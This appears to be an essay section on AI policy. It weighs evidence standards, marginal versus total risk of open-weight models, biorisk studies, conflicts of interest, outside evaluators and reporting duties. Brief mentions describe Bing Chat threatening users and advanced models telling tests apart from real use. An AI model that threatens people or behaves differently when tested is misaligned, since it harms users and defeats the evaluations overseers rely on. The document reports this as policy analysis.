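In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but object to treating a lack of it as a reason to postpone all regulation. They criticise Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, among others. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI.

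However, developers hold much of the information needed to understand those risks. If legislators wait for evidence before requiring disclosure, the evidence may never appear. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on it.

Casper and colleagues compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

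This history shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for AI and biological attacks. The examples also include only warnings that proved right. Other warnings, such as the one about GPT-2, look exaggerated in retrospect.

Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to test a model and report the results. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process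 one, because a process rule will produce more evidence.

This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. But that article asks for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", and also calls for model registration, testing and incident reports. Both groups could consistently support reporting duties like those in California's SB 53. Process rules do not settle what a government should do if the reports are alarming but inconclusive, the situation Anthropic faced with Opus 4.

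### Harms that are hard to demonstrate

Some harms build up too slowly for any single test to reveal. A trial can count how many novices produce a harmless virus, but it can't easily measure how years of low-cost fraud and propaganda affect people's trust in one another. Casper and colleagues warn that researchers neglect problems that are hard to measure, such as social bias. Developers can train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain in its associations.

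Karnofsky's primer concedes that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and suggests that it may be better to respond to such harms once people notice them. That is reasonable if society can recover from the early incidents. But it still leaves policy biased towards misuse that researchers can simulate in a laboratory, whether or not that misuse does the most damage.

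A good safety record can be misleading when the disaster in question is unprecedented. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. A spacecraft that fails on 7 percent of its flights will still complete nine in a row about half the time. A few years without an AI-assisted biological attack are similarly weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. But they are not evidence that the risk is high, so this argument supports looking for other evidence more than it supports any particular restraint.

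Evidence can also arrive after a model is in use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), testing before release has become harder because the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can effectively withdraw downloaded weights.

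This difference affects how long it is worth waiting for a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage a month. If a company offered the model as a service without testing it, and would notice any danger and withdraw it after two months, the expected damage would be $200 million. If the company published the weights and defences took two years to catch up, the expected damage would be $2.4 billion. If a test would reliably reveal the danger but waiting for it would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, it would be worth waiting before publishing the weights, but not before offering the model as a service.

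### The marginal-risk objection

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues emphasise the benefits that would be lost by restricting open models. Researchers need the weights for many kinds of safety and security work. The filters on closed models block some legitimate studies, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the market.

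Kapoor and colleagues want critics of open models to show a marginal risk, meaning a risk beyond what closed models or existing technology already pose. They warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail too. They also ask whether restricting the model is the best way to prevent the harm. Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of models that can make sexual images of people without their consent, because image models can run on a phone. They favour acting against versions tailored to make these images and against the distribution of the images.

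The objection is a good test of whether a particular restriction would help, but a poor test of whether the overall risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. If developers accept any release that raises the risk by no more than 10 percent over the previous one, the risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after 10 releases and 6.7 times after 20.

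Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The comparison works less well for AI because a new open model adds to the ones people have already downloaded, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. AI developers also have no shared baseline, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

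Since a fixed baseline also has drawbacks, it seems better to measure both marginal and total risk. Marginal risk shows whether restricting one model would achieve much, and total risk shows whether society needs stronger defences whether or not that model is restricted. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers still seldom assess even marginal risk systematically.

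### Doubts about the biological threat

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, Peppin and colleagues questioned whether the evidence justified so much attention to biology. They looked at whether chatbots might help an attacker find information and plan, and whether specialised tools might help design more harmful toxins or pathogens.

No chatbot trial they reviewed had clearly shown a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. They also found no study connecting better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. For design tools, they found no known case of misuse causing harm. The data needed to train such tools is expensive and often private, so they expected uneven progress. They wanted developers and governments to analyse every stage of an attack and to pay more attention to specialised biological models than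 to all general chatbots.

Later evidence has weakened part of this case. Models clearly helped novices with computer-based tasks, and design tools produced sequences that DNA screening missed. But the laboratory trial supported Peppin and colleagues' main point, that success on paper does not easily carry over to physical work. They also called the threat a future risk and said that dismissing it would be "irresponsible".

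Stephen Casper is an author of both this paper and the criticism of evidence-based policy. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think that the biological evidence is weak and conclude that governments should make developers collect better evidence.

### Conflicts of interest and public trust

Another objection is that companies benefit from warning about AI's dangers. Peppin and colleagues note that press coverage featuring industry chief executives helped bring biological risk to policymakers' attention. A company that warns that its model is dangerously capable is also advertising the model's capability. If the warning leads to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, it may protect them from smaller rivals and open models. Yann LeCun made this charge after Anthropic reported the 2025 espionage campaign.

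But companies also have reasons to understate danger. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under Anthropic's old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked certain capabilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit. Officials gave developers another reason for silence when they used Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos to justify the suspension of Fable 5.

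A company's motives do not show whether it is exaggerating, but its warning is more credible when the remedy burdens the company itself. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 was fairly credible in this respect because the company put burdensome safeguards on its own model. A warning that mainly supports restrictions on competitors could still be right, but it needs more independent evidence.

The same caution applies to people who ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues object that 5 of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. Those five included a vice-president of Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A note was later added to the article that some authors had other affiliations, but these were not listed. Peppin and colleagues also include employees of two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral, but their paper discloses this.

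Outside testing does not guarantee a variety of testers either. Peppin and colleagues found that the contractor Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four chatbot studies they compared. Deloitte acquired Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial. Because few organisations have the necessary expertise, a flaw in one contractor's methods could affect several apparently separate results.

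Repeated alarms might also make the public stop listening. Karnofsky fears that if one company paused on uncertain evidence, people would mostly see it as "crying wolf". He offers no measurement to support this prediction. Broken promises can damage trust too. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its pause commitment, which many had understood to be binding. A developer can reduce both dangers by stating how weak its evidence is and how firm its promises are.

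### Outside evaluators

One remedy for conflicts of interest is to let someone else judge the evidence. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 required this only when the model was extremely capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader review. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would help to create them.

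Governments have conflicts of interest too. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the secret cyber threshold and also decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

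The paper also recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would make it harder for officials to favour a company without explaining why, which was one of the main worries about informal licensing.

The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They could probably catch a technical error, but they work for the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they might find it harder to resist political pressure. Their findings would also remain mostly secret. A second assessor, independent of the department and allowed to publish a short unclassified judgement, would do more to reassure the public.

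### Duties to collect and report evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 rules that would produce evidence without requiring anyone to prove a particular danger first. Several of them would fill gaps in the evidence on misuse:

| Duty or protection | Gap it could help fill |
|---|---|
| Registering powerful models, even if nobody outside will use them | Officials may not know that a model exists |
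| Independent assessments that describe the testers' access and methods | Outsiders can't judge a developer's own tests |
| Regular reports on how people use a released model | Tests before release miss later misuse |
| Incident reports | Companies can't learn from one another's failures |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Companies can hide unwelcome results |

They answer the objection about cost by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want.

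A greater danger is that companies will produce long documents that reveal little. Casper and colleagues propose giving the authorities unredacted versions and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 gave courts this role. US officials have since begun to collect more information themselves. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. The group commissioned a report on cyber, biological and control risks and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

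Reports are most useful if readers can compare them. As an example of the difficulty, Peppin and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 finding that Claude 3 provided "minor uplift", which the company reported without a sample size or clear information about statistical significance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a March 2025 brief on reporting tiers for biological safety tests on its *Publications* page, so developers have at least begun to work on the problem.

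A good standard for trials would require researchers to state who took part, what the control group could use, which model and safeguards they tested, and how large an effect they could have detected. They should choose the main measure before seeing the results and disclose who paid for the trial and whether the developer could block publication. None of this would tell an attacker how to make a weapon, and officials could receive the hazardous details separately.

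### A standard of proof that depends on the stakes

Better reporting will not remove all the uncertainty, so developers and governments also need a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI refused to "wait and see" whether a biological attack would happen. It admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but said it would act early "given the stakes". It was investing in laboratory trials but did not wait for their results.

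This amounts to requiring less proof when the possible harm is greater. But the standard should also depend on how burdensome and how reversible the restraint is. A plausible route to serious harm could be enough to require testing and reports. Evidence that a model helps with a difficult step could justify a filter or vetted access. Withholding a model for a long time should require much stronger evidence that it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere.

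Developers cannot take back a powerful model's weights once they have published them, so a short delay for testing is easier to justify than it is for a model they can withdraw. A permanent ban would still need much more evidence than a delay.

A legislature could write such a scale into law, but it would also have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. A developer would gain from slow or weak testing if the restraint ended automatically, while officials would have little reason to finish the tests if it continued automatically. A review date with a named independent assessor would put some pressure on both parties, provided the developer had to supply the model and the officials had to publish their reasons for continuing the restraint.
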